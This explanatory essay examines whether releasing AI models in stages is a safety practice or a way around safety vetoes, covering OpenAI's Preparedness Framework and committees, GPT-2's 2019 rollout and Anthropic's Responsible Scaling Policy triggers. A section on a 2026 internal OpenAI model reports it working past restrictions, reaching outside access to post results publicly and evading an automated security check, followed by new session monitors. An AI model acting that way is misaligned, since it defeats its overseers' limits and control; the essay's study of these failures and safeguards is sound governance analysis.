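# When releasing AI in stages is a safety practice and when it evades a safety veto

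## What staged release is, and where it meets a safety veto

Staged release means making an AI model available in planned steps, each of which reaches more people or enables more of the model's capabilities. A developer might let its own staff use a new model for a month, then open it to a few partner companies, then to paying customers, then to the public. Supporters consider this a safety practice because problems turn up while few people are exposed to them. Critics worry about developers where a committee can veto a release on safety grounds. If management splits the release into small enough steps, the committee may never face a decision it can veto.

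### Staged release and iterative deployment

Staged release and iterative deployment are different practices, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a staged release, a developer gradually widens access to one model or family of models. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to make the next model safer. A company can do either without the other. It could open a model to everyone on day one and still use what it learns to improve the successor, or it could spread a release over six months and ignore what early users reported.

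Developers' wording blurs the line between iterative deployment and staged release. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said its safety framework rests partly on "iterative deployment". The framework itself lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as a safeguard, which is staged release. The distinction matters for review because iterative deployment gives reviewers a new model to examine each time. In a staged release, the model may not change at all between the first step and the last, so it is easy to argue that the original review still holds.

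Three things define a stage: who has access, to which capabilities, and under which safeguards. A change in any of them makes a new stage, which gives developers at least six ways to divide a release:

- By model size: OpenAI published small versions of GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, before the largest.
- By group of users: Microsoft opened its Bing Chat assistant as a limited preview before the broader launch.
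- By capability: a model starts out answering in text only, and later the developer lets it browse the web.
- By safeguards: a model refuses every request to write attack software, and later the developer relaxes the refusals for vetted security researchers.
- By region: a chatbot opens in one country and reaches others some months later.
- By internal use first: the developer's employees work with the model before any customer does.

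Internal deployment, meaning practical use by the developer's own staff, is easy to overlook because nobody outside has the model yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, employees can give a model at the internal stage access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. This access raises the risk because the model can act on live systems before any customer has used it.

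A staged release may have a gate, which is a decision that can stop the release, between two stages. If a timetable moves a model from partners to the public on a fixed date, the release has stages but no gate. A developer that regrets a step can attempt a rollback, which means withdrawing the model or restoring an earlier version.

### Who can say no

A safety veto is the power of a named body to forbid a training run or a release on safety grounds. A board committee, a joint board of two companies or an internal group may hold the veto or advise on its use. Vetoes vary considerably in strength, depending on what happens if the body does nothing. Inaction blocks a release if management needs the body's consent, but allows it if the body only has the right to step in.

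OpenAI has an internal group and a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company building and selling the models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, based on a statement by Delaware's attorney general, that the committee can "oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology and stop the release of a new product. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a former employee interprets the same settlement to mean that the committee may also require mitigations short of a halt.

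The committee's independence from the people it might overrule is a separate question. Obsolete also reported that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the boards of the nonprofit and the company were identical except for Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the committee. The Delaware settlement gave OpenAI one year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

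Opponents of the restructuring disagree about what this amounts to. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal and described the Foundation as having "approval rights" over safety decisions. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control is illusory because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the for-profit. They could both be correct, since the statement is about the nonprofit's legal authority and Weissman is talking about whether it uses that authority. But "approval rights" may not be the same as a power to stop a release. The attorney general's wording, as reported, fits the weaker reading, in which a release goes ahead if no one objects.

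The Safety Advisory Group is a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, and it has no veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, the group reviews the evidence on each covered model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster," as OpenAI puts it. Above management, the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision. In November 2026 OpenAI described much the same arrangement more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and that the committee oversees them.

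Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review by the board before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft described a duty to review, but did not claim there that the board could forbid a release. The statement dates from October 2023, so it is not evidence of the board's powers today. The board matters here mostly because people later disputed whether particular launches went through it.

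At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the nearest equivalent is a document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It links what a model can do to the safeguards Anthropic must have in place, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own reporting system parallels it. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards fell short, which worked as a kind of veto by rule. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

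### The Preparedness Framework and its two levels

Most disputes in this field are about exactly what triggers a review, so it helps to know how at least one rulebook works. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and issued the second version on 15 April 2025. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that might lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

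Each kind has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical one could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from start to finish given only a goal.

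The results of automated tests, and of expert investigation if the advisory group wants it, go into a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which explains how the harm could occur in the proposed deployment, which safeguards would prevent it and how much risk remains. The advisory group reviews both reports before management decides. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

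The two levels affect staged release differently. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. In biology, misuse safeguards are required before *external* deployment, so an internal stage can come first. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord, before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever the release plans, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model may therefore be too dangerous to keep developing, a risk that staged release would not address.

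On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level in any category. The 2025 framework included worked examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework two weeks before the designation. *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version and itself set out the safeguards for critical capabilities.

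### Four steps and one approval

Suppose a company's charter requires the safety committee's approval before any model is released. Management opens a new model first to the company's own staff, then to 20 firms, then to 2,000, and then to everyone. The charter's rule doesn't specify which of these steps counts as the release, so it is unclear when management needs the committee's approval.

Management can say that staff use is not a release, since nobody outside the company has the model. But if the worry is that the model will misbehave on live systems, the exposure began with staff use. The 20 firms have signed contracts, and management calls their access a pilot. It calls access for 2,000 firms a preview, although some of them have already built products on the model and are passing its output to their own customers. Only the fourth step is one that everyone would call a release, so that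 is when the committee meets.

The committee is considering a proposal to expand access from 2,000 firms to the public, after some months without a disaster. The marginal risk, meaning the risk this step adds to what is already available, may look modest. Nobody has asked the committee to weigh the cumulative risk, meaning the total for all the stages measured from before the first, which it would have weighed if management had asked at the start. If the committee now concludes that the model should never have been released, refusing the fourth step won't be enough. The model would also have to be rolled back from 2,000 paying customers, which the charter gives the committee no power to order.

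Piecemeal evasion means dividing a release into steps so that no step or combination of steps gets the review the whole release would have had. Nobody in the story needs to be acting in bad faith, since management used each label in a fairly normal way.

OpenAI's rules settle part of the example. The Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, so the model needs review before the 20 firms get access. The framework also covers the staff stage if the model is an agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) much more capable than earlier ones. The move from 20 firms to 2,000 is less clear. A change in deployment conditions triggers a new review if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding significant features, but not adding customers.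 Adding customers could still count, because one accepted argument for safety is "trust-based access", the claim that the people admitted will not misuse the model, and the conduct of 20 vetted firms is weak evidence about 2,000. But someone has to notice this problem, and in ambiguous cases the advisory group decides whether the framework applies.

The newer three-stage scheme has a similar gap. OpenAI requires a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, but under its definitions the last three steps of the example all seem to fall within external deployment, so moving between them would not trigger that review. The Safety and Security Committee's power to stop "the release of a new product" has the same problem as the charter, since a pilot may not be a product, and by the fourth step the product is hardly new.

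### Three positions

Some argue that developers should release AI in stages in order to learn, because small-scale real use exposes dangers that laboratory tests miss, and does so while those dangers are still easy to fix. Others distrust staging because a series of individually harmless steps can lead to a release that a safety body would have refused if asked to approve it all at once. A third group would allow staging only if someone with the power to stop the release decides before each step whether to proceed.

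Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely how much developers can learn from a small release and whether they can reverse it. If 20 firms behave much as the public will, a pilot is good evidence about a launch. But if the danger comes from rare, determined attackers, a pilot without incidents is very weak evidence. A developer can switch off a service on its own servers, but it cannot recall model weights that strangers have downloaded or undo an attack. People who expect small releases to be informative and reversible tend to see gates as a burdensome formality.

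The institution also needs someone to add up the risk across all the stages, because otherwise each reviewer sees only the latest increment. It also needs someone to decide when a step counts as a release. In the invented company, management made that decision, and management wanted the model released.

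## The case for releasing in stages to learn from real use

Supporters of staged release would say that lack of evidence is a bigger problem for the committee than management's labels. They would argue that nobody knows enough about a model to make a good decision before anyone has used it, so a committee that insists on judging the whole release at the start does so when it has the least evidence. OpenAI has made similar arguments for years. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes what the company learned from its own staff's use of a new model, states, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI's 2025 statement of principles, went further, claiming that if AI advances gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

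If this is right, refusing to release a model also has a safety drawback, because the developer gives up information that could have made this model or the next one safer.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and OpenAI reported occasional errors, such as fires burning under water. But OpenAI worried that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

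So OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone run the model), its training data and its training code. It called this an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It first announced a staged release in May, when it said it would leave time after each release to study the effects. It also began sharing the larger versions with partners before publishing them.

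| Model (parameters) | Public release | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | not given |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The table uses OpenAI's parameter counts from August onward. OpenAI's early posts list the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible each model's text was.

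Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with the 355M model, who else was likely to publish something similar, how people were already using the small model, and the demand for beneficial uses. It concluded that the 355M model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and that many other groups could already train an equivalent model. Along with the weights, it published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and sampling setting, including samples from the two larger models it was still withholding. This let researchers start work on detection and bias before those models were released.

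By August OpenAI had more evidence, and much of it was unwelcome. When it released the 774M model, it reported that Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the figure partly reflects human selection. Detection also looked hard. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s, and did worse once someone had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on chosen texts. OpenAI wrote that the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models in general, but its post didn't explain why it released the 774M model despite the findings.

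Four outside institutions were by then analysing both the 774M model and the unreleased full one. Cornell was studying how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was checking whether detectors still worked after GPT-2 was fine-tuned. OpenAI planned to publish the full model in a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774M model or a partner's findings could change the plan. This was the closest thing GPT-2 had to a formal condition for publishing the full model, but OpenAI did not say how much misuse, or what kind of finding, would be enough to stop the release.

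OpenAI released the full model in November, together with findings from the period since the previous release. Researchers at Middlebury had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and shown that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI published the detector even though this would help people evade it. While monitoring for misuse, the company had found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

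The lack of cases of misuse is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could run the model privately. OpenAI could look for public traces of misuse but could not observe private use, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI also cited the credibility scores as a reason to release the full model. That model scored only 0.19 points above the 774M model, so the last step seemed small. OpenAI had already taken the larger step from 355M to 774M, which added 0.65 points. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and even the combined 0.84 points is modest on a ten-point scale. But reasoning from marginal risk makes the last step look easier to justify than the whole release.

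Other groups had released larger language models since August, so withholding GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI said it finished the plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### The objections of 2019

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI had given selected news outlets a demo while withholding the full GPT-2 model, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). A day after the announcement, the teaching group fast.ai published a more measured response, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). It made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model.

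The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. It answered the objection that Photoshop already allowed fake media by arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. OpenAI was also accused of hype, and it surely got publicity out of GPT-2, but a stunt would not have needed months of partner research, some of it unflattering to the model.

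The critics have a better case on the danger itself, since the feared wave of machine-written disinformation did not arrive in 2019. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement. Clark still thinks well-grounded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but says he and others have been bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He considers this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy today.

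One answer is that nobody knew in advance that GPT-2 was harmless. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that OpenAI went slowly to test this while it could still turn the model off. That is only partly true of GPT-2. OpenAI could cancel later stages, but it published weights at every stage and could not take back those it had already released.

Critics also doubted that withholding the model would achieve anything, because others could build their own. OpenAI had conceded in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and said it only wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, but OpenAI knew of no public release at GPT-2's full size of 1.5 billion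 parameters. Hugging Face, which develops language software, chose not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of GROVER, their similar system. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own generator. Replication did not immediately lead to publication, and OpenAI's example may have been part of the reason. The restraint lasted only months, and by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train, according to Willison.

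The value of the delay therefore depends on what people did with it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's plan as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. The paper recommends that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may worry about losing access if they publish embarrassing results. OpenAI had no such board and ran its own partnerships, although Middlebury's propaganda findings suggest that its partners could report bad news.

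A developer also has to keep control of the model long enough for people to learn from each stage. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering access on its own servers, intending to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

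### The general argument

GPT-2 is one case, and an easy one given how little the model could do. The general argument rests on four premises:

1. Tests before release cannot reproduce what happens in real use.
2. Harms that come to light early are small enough to fix.
3. People and institutions adapt better if AI reaches them gradually.
4. The next system will resemble the current one closely enough for lessons to carry over.

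Staged release of a single model mainly needs the first two, while iterative deployment also needs the fourth. GPT-2's staged release relied on the fourth too, to a lesser degree, because each stage was a different model. Three months without apparent problems from the 355M version were only indirect evidence about the 774M version.

Much of the early evidence for the first premise is in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API. Customers sent requests to a model on OpenAI's servers and never held the weights, so OpenAI could monitor how they used it, which it could not do with GPT-2. OpenAI started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much they could use the model.

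OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and for malware from its code-writing model Codex. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had listed spam as a worry in 2019, but disinformation got more attention, and the GPT-2 partners had spent months on fake news and extremist propaganda. The API experience supports the first premise well. It also makes the GPT-2 research look less useful as preparation, since much of that research concerned misuse that turned out to be only part of the problem.

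OpenAI had also designed one safeguard around the wrong risk. In past influence operations, people wrote long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. It then ran a pilot with a few customers who wanted longer texts and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. This is one of the clearest early examples of learning from a small stage, because the pilot gave OpenAI reason to doubt a plausible theory about the danger before it widened access.

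Academic benchmarks didn't help much either. Some covered only a narrow question, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, though the models' risks lie in the text they write. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic output and classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm, then used them to improve its models' training data. It admitted it had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

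All of this comes from OpenAI, which was selling the product whose release it was defending. "Hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret without knowing how many others OpenAI missed, and the company itself asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect. The finding that the misuse differed from the forecast is more convincing, because OpenAI was admitting it had guessed wrong.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which chief executive Sam Altman wrote in 2023, is the fullest statement of the second and third premises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wanted to deploy weaker systems first to avoid "one shot to get it right" situations, and to let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes are low here because the model is weak, whereas in a staged release they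 are low because few people have the model, which gives less protection if a single user can do great harm. A small group may also not include the people who would do the worst things.

Altman argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. This is plausible, but OpenAI offers no measurement of it. Legislatures take years to pass laws, so the argument supports long intervals between stages, and a developer that releases a new model every few months can claim less of the benefit. Release can also speed up AI development. One of ChatGPT's main effects, thezvi argues, was a massive rise in spending on language models.

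Altman also said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits, for example because deployment was empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race. In 2025, OpenAI said it might instead test a dangerous model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model had produced. Neither document specifies who would decide that the risks outweighed the benefits.

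Of these premises, OpenAI defended the fourth most directly in 2025. It argued that AI has been growing more useful in steady increments, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Critics such as Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubt that OpenAI's releases are similar enough for lessons to carry over. OpenAI itself cautioned that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

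### Miles Brundage and the meaning of GPT-2

In 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation for why it had withheld GPT-2. It wrote that it had expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that the only way to practise for the jump was to treat the weak systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects gradual progress and has adopted iterative deployment instead.

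Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 discussions and was the first-named author of the 2022 account of API misuse. In March 2025 he accused the company of rewriting history, Nolan reported. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. In his view, none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He also said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

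The 2019 posts mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, dangers a language model can pose whether or not AGI arrives suddenly. From May it followed a step-by-step plan and published findings along the way. OpenAI's version is right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal, though a rehearsal can prepare for gradual change as well as sudden change. The February announcement described an experiment that might guide later decisions, and in November the company finished the plan for the sake of developers of "future powerful models".

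OpenAI also seems to have edited the disputed passage. As thezvi quoted it, the passage read that OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, but it now reads "initially didn't release". The correction matters because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and then published it in four steps, which makes it a poor example of an alternative to gradual release.

Brundage's larger complaint was that the post put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns. He thought it treated concerns as alarmist by default, so that only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify holding a model back, and he called this mentality very dangerous for advanced systems. The same problem can arise in any staged release. When nothing goes wrong at a small stage, a developer can conclude either that its caution was unnecessary or that the caution made it safe to find out what would happen. A developer that always draws the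 first conclusion will become less careful after every uneventful release, however little the release tested. OpenAI's record does not show that it always reasons this way, but its account of GPT-2 comes close.

### A long-running model in internal use, 2026

The best recent evidence for learning in stages comes from a model that OpenAI had not released to the public. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when it gave some staff limited, monitored access to the model, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

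The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing deployment tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to report results only on the company's internal chat, but it got past the barriers to outside access and posted them on a public site. In another, it evaded an automated security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI noted that each action in such a sequence may look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. Critics say the same about releasing AI in small steps.

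OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models forgot their instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to keep track of them. It also built a monitor that follows each session from start to finish and can pause it and alert the user, and it gave staff better tools for inspecting what the model had done. To check the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

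This fits the first two premises well. The old tests were designed for shorter tasks, and the failures appeared when the model had hours to keep trying. Because only some employees had access, OpenAI could stop using the model without withdrawing a product from customers. It also fixed the problems before expanding access, which is how supporters say staging should work.

But the account is OpenAI's own, and it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it, including how many people used the model, how often it misbehaved, how long the pause lasted and who ordered it. The replay was small, and OpenAI cautions that the model might not attempt the same misbehaviour the second time, which makes it harder to credit the safeguards for the improvement. At least one of the failures also occurred during an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, not in ordinary staff work. So part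 of the lesson may be that OpenAI needed longer and more realistic tests, which it could have run before giving staff access.

The internal stage did not fully contain the model either. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but others had already seen it. The submission described a faster way to train a small language model, and six later record-setting entries on the benchmark cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The disclosure appears to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not reverse it.

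## The objection that risk builds up without review of the whole

Even if small releases teach a developer a lot, critics of staging worry that a series of them can get past a safety committee. They point to at least four mechanisms. Steps can be too small to trigger a review. Reviewers can compare each step only with the one before it. A company can build up commitments that make refusal difficult. And the public can bear the risks of a test it never agreed to. It helps to consider these separately because a rule that fixes one may do nothing about the others.

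### Steps too small to trigger a review

Reviews take time, so most rulebooks require them only for changes above a certain size. That threshold may be sensible for a single change but still let a long series of them through. Suppose a developer must call in its reviewers for any "major" update to an assistant. Over a year, the developer lengthens the tasks the assistant can handle, lets it run code, connects it to customers' email and relaxes a few refusals. None of these updates would be considered major on its own, but the assistant in December would be very different from the one in January.

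Risk can grow even when the developer changes nothing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities. People keep finding better ways to prompt models and better software to run them in, so a model that passed its review a year ago may be able to do more today.

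Robert Trager, who doubted that lessons carry over between OpenAI's releases, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. With larger changes, a developer learns less from each release about the next. But frequent minor changes are also the least likely to trigger a review, so a developer may never have to stop and assess them as a whole.

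In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explained that it could now improve models more often and with less training, so it needed automated evaluations that could keep up, plus periodic "deeper dives" to validate them. This is a decent answer to the objection for changes in what a model can do. It helps less with changes in who has access to the model, because the same capability tests on the same model will give roughly the same results whether it has 20 customers or 20 million.

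### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is often the right thing to measure. If a dangerous manual is already in every library, one more copy adds little danger. But measuring marginal risk becomes a problem when the developer itself put the earlier copies there.

Suppose a service carries a 1% chance per year of contributing to severe harm, and each of eight expansions adds half a percentage point. A reviewer who looks only at increments sees a half-point increase each time, but the total rises to 5%, which the company might have rejected at the start. The last step of the GPT-2 release was a mild example of this.

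Rivals can also move the baseline by releasing their own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) tried to prevent this by measuring the danger of its models against sources such as search engines and textbooks, excluding other companies' language models. It warned that there could otherwise be a "race to the bottom", with each company citing the others' dangerous models as a reason to release its own.

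OpenAI's framework uses baselines fixed by date. It measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so later AI models aren't part of the baseline. For AI self-improvement, it compares a model's effect with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. But a company can change its safeguards without changing the threshold. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report on the same framework, OpenAI may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI could then still classify its own model as High but require less protection for it.

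Anthropic has since moved towards marginal risk as well. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, says the company used to commit to bringing its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

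This is the best reply to the complaint about moving baselines, and it applies to any rule that binds only one company. But two companies can also use it to justify their releases by pointing to each other's latest model. Both may be right that their own release adds little risk, while their combined risk keeps rising.

Anthropic's policy does require a review of total risk, through periodic Risk Reports that must analyse the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve these reports and then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit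 Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. When the marginal argument plays "a major role", the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

That last condition leaves some room for judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes the February version as requiring this approval whenever a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The July text uses "major" instead, so someone at Anthropic has to decide whether the argument was major or merely helpful. GovAI also points out that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it goes ahead. Counting the total risk is better than ignoring it, but Anthropic can still proceed after publishing it.

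### Rules that count accumulated change

Developers can keep small steps from escaping review by measuring them all from the same starting point. Anthropic's earlier policies did this using both elapsed time and "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to reach a model's performance without improvements in technique.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Trigger by capability | Trigger by time |
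|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute | Every three months |
| May 2025 | Fourfold increase since the last fully assessed model | Six months of accumulated improvements |
| July 2026 | A public model "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The 2023 version also had a safety buffer. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still have only two-thirds of that dangerous amount. In theory, the buffer was large enough, provided Anthropic had set the warning level correctly.

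Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the baseline more clearly. It required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, and said that below this level "no further testing is necessary". Using the last *assessed* model as the baseline matters a lot. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. If Anthropic compared each model only with its predecessor, none would come near the fourfold increase that triggers an assessment, even though the tenth release would have about 58 times the effective compute of the original. Compared with the last assessed model, the fourth release would have about five times the effective compute, so Anthropic would have to assess it.

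The time trigger covered improvements that effective compute did not capture, such as better fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic used calendar months as a proxy for these because it had no more precise way to measure their effect. The proxy is crude, but a date is harder to dispute than an estimate of capability.

Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024. It explained that the shorter cycle made its teams concentrate on frequent evaluations rather than on running more comprehensive ones and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying that nobody yet knew enough about evaluations to decide how large the buffer should be. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the new schedule weaker. The post also objected that Anthropic would only check "routinely" whether six months had passed, rather than promise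 a full assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied in the comments that they didn't understand this objection.

Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is a fair reply to anyone who wants a full review of every small change, since reviewers who are always reviewing may do it badly. But the same employee conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation", meaning that Anthropic's tests had not shown everything its models could do, though the employee thought the models were far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. Under-elicitation makes a capability trigger less reliable, because a developer that underestimates its models can also underestimate how much they have improved. A time-based trigger avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on capability estimates.

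The July 2026 policy has no fourfold trigger. It requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A system card, the document published with a new model, can count as such an analysis, so the baseline for comparison can move with every release. A series of models that each improve a little, each with its own system card, might never require an extra analysis.

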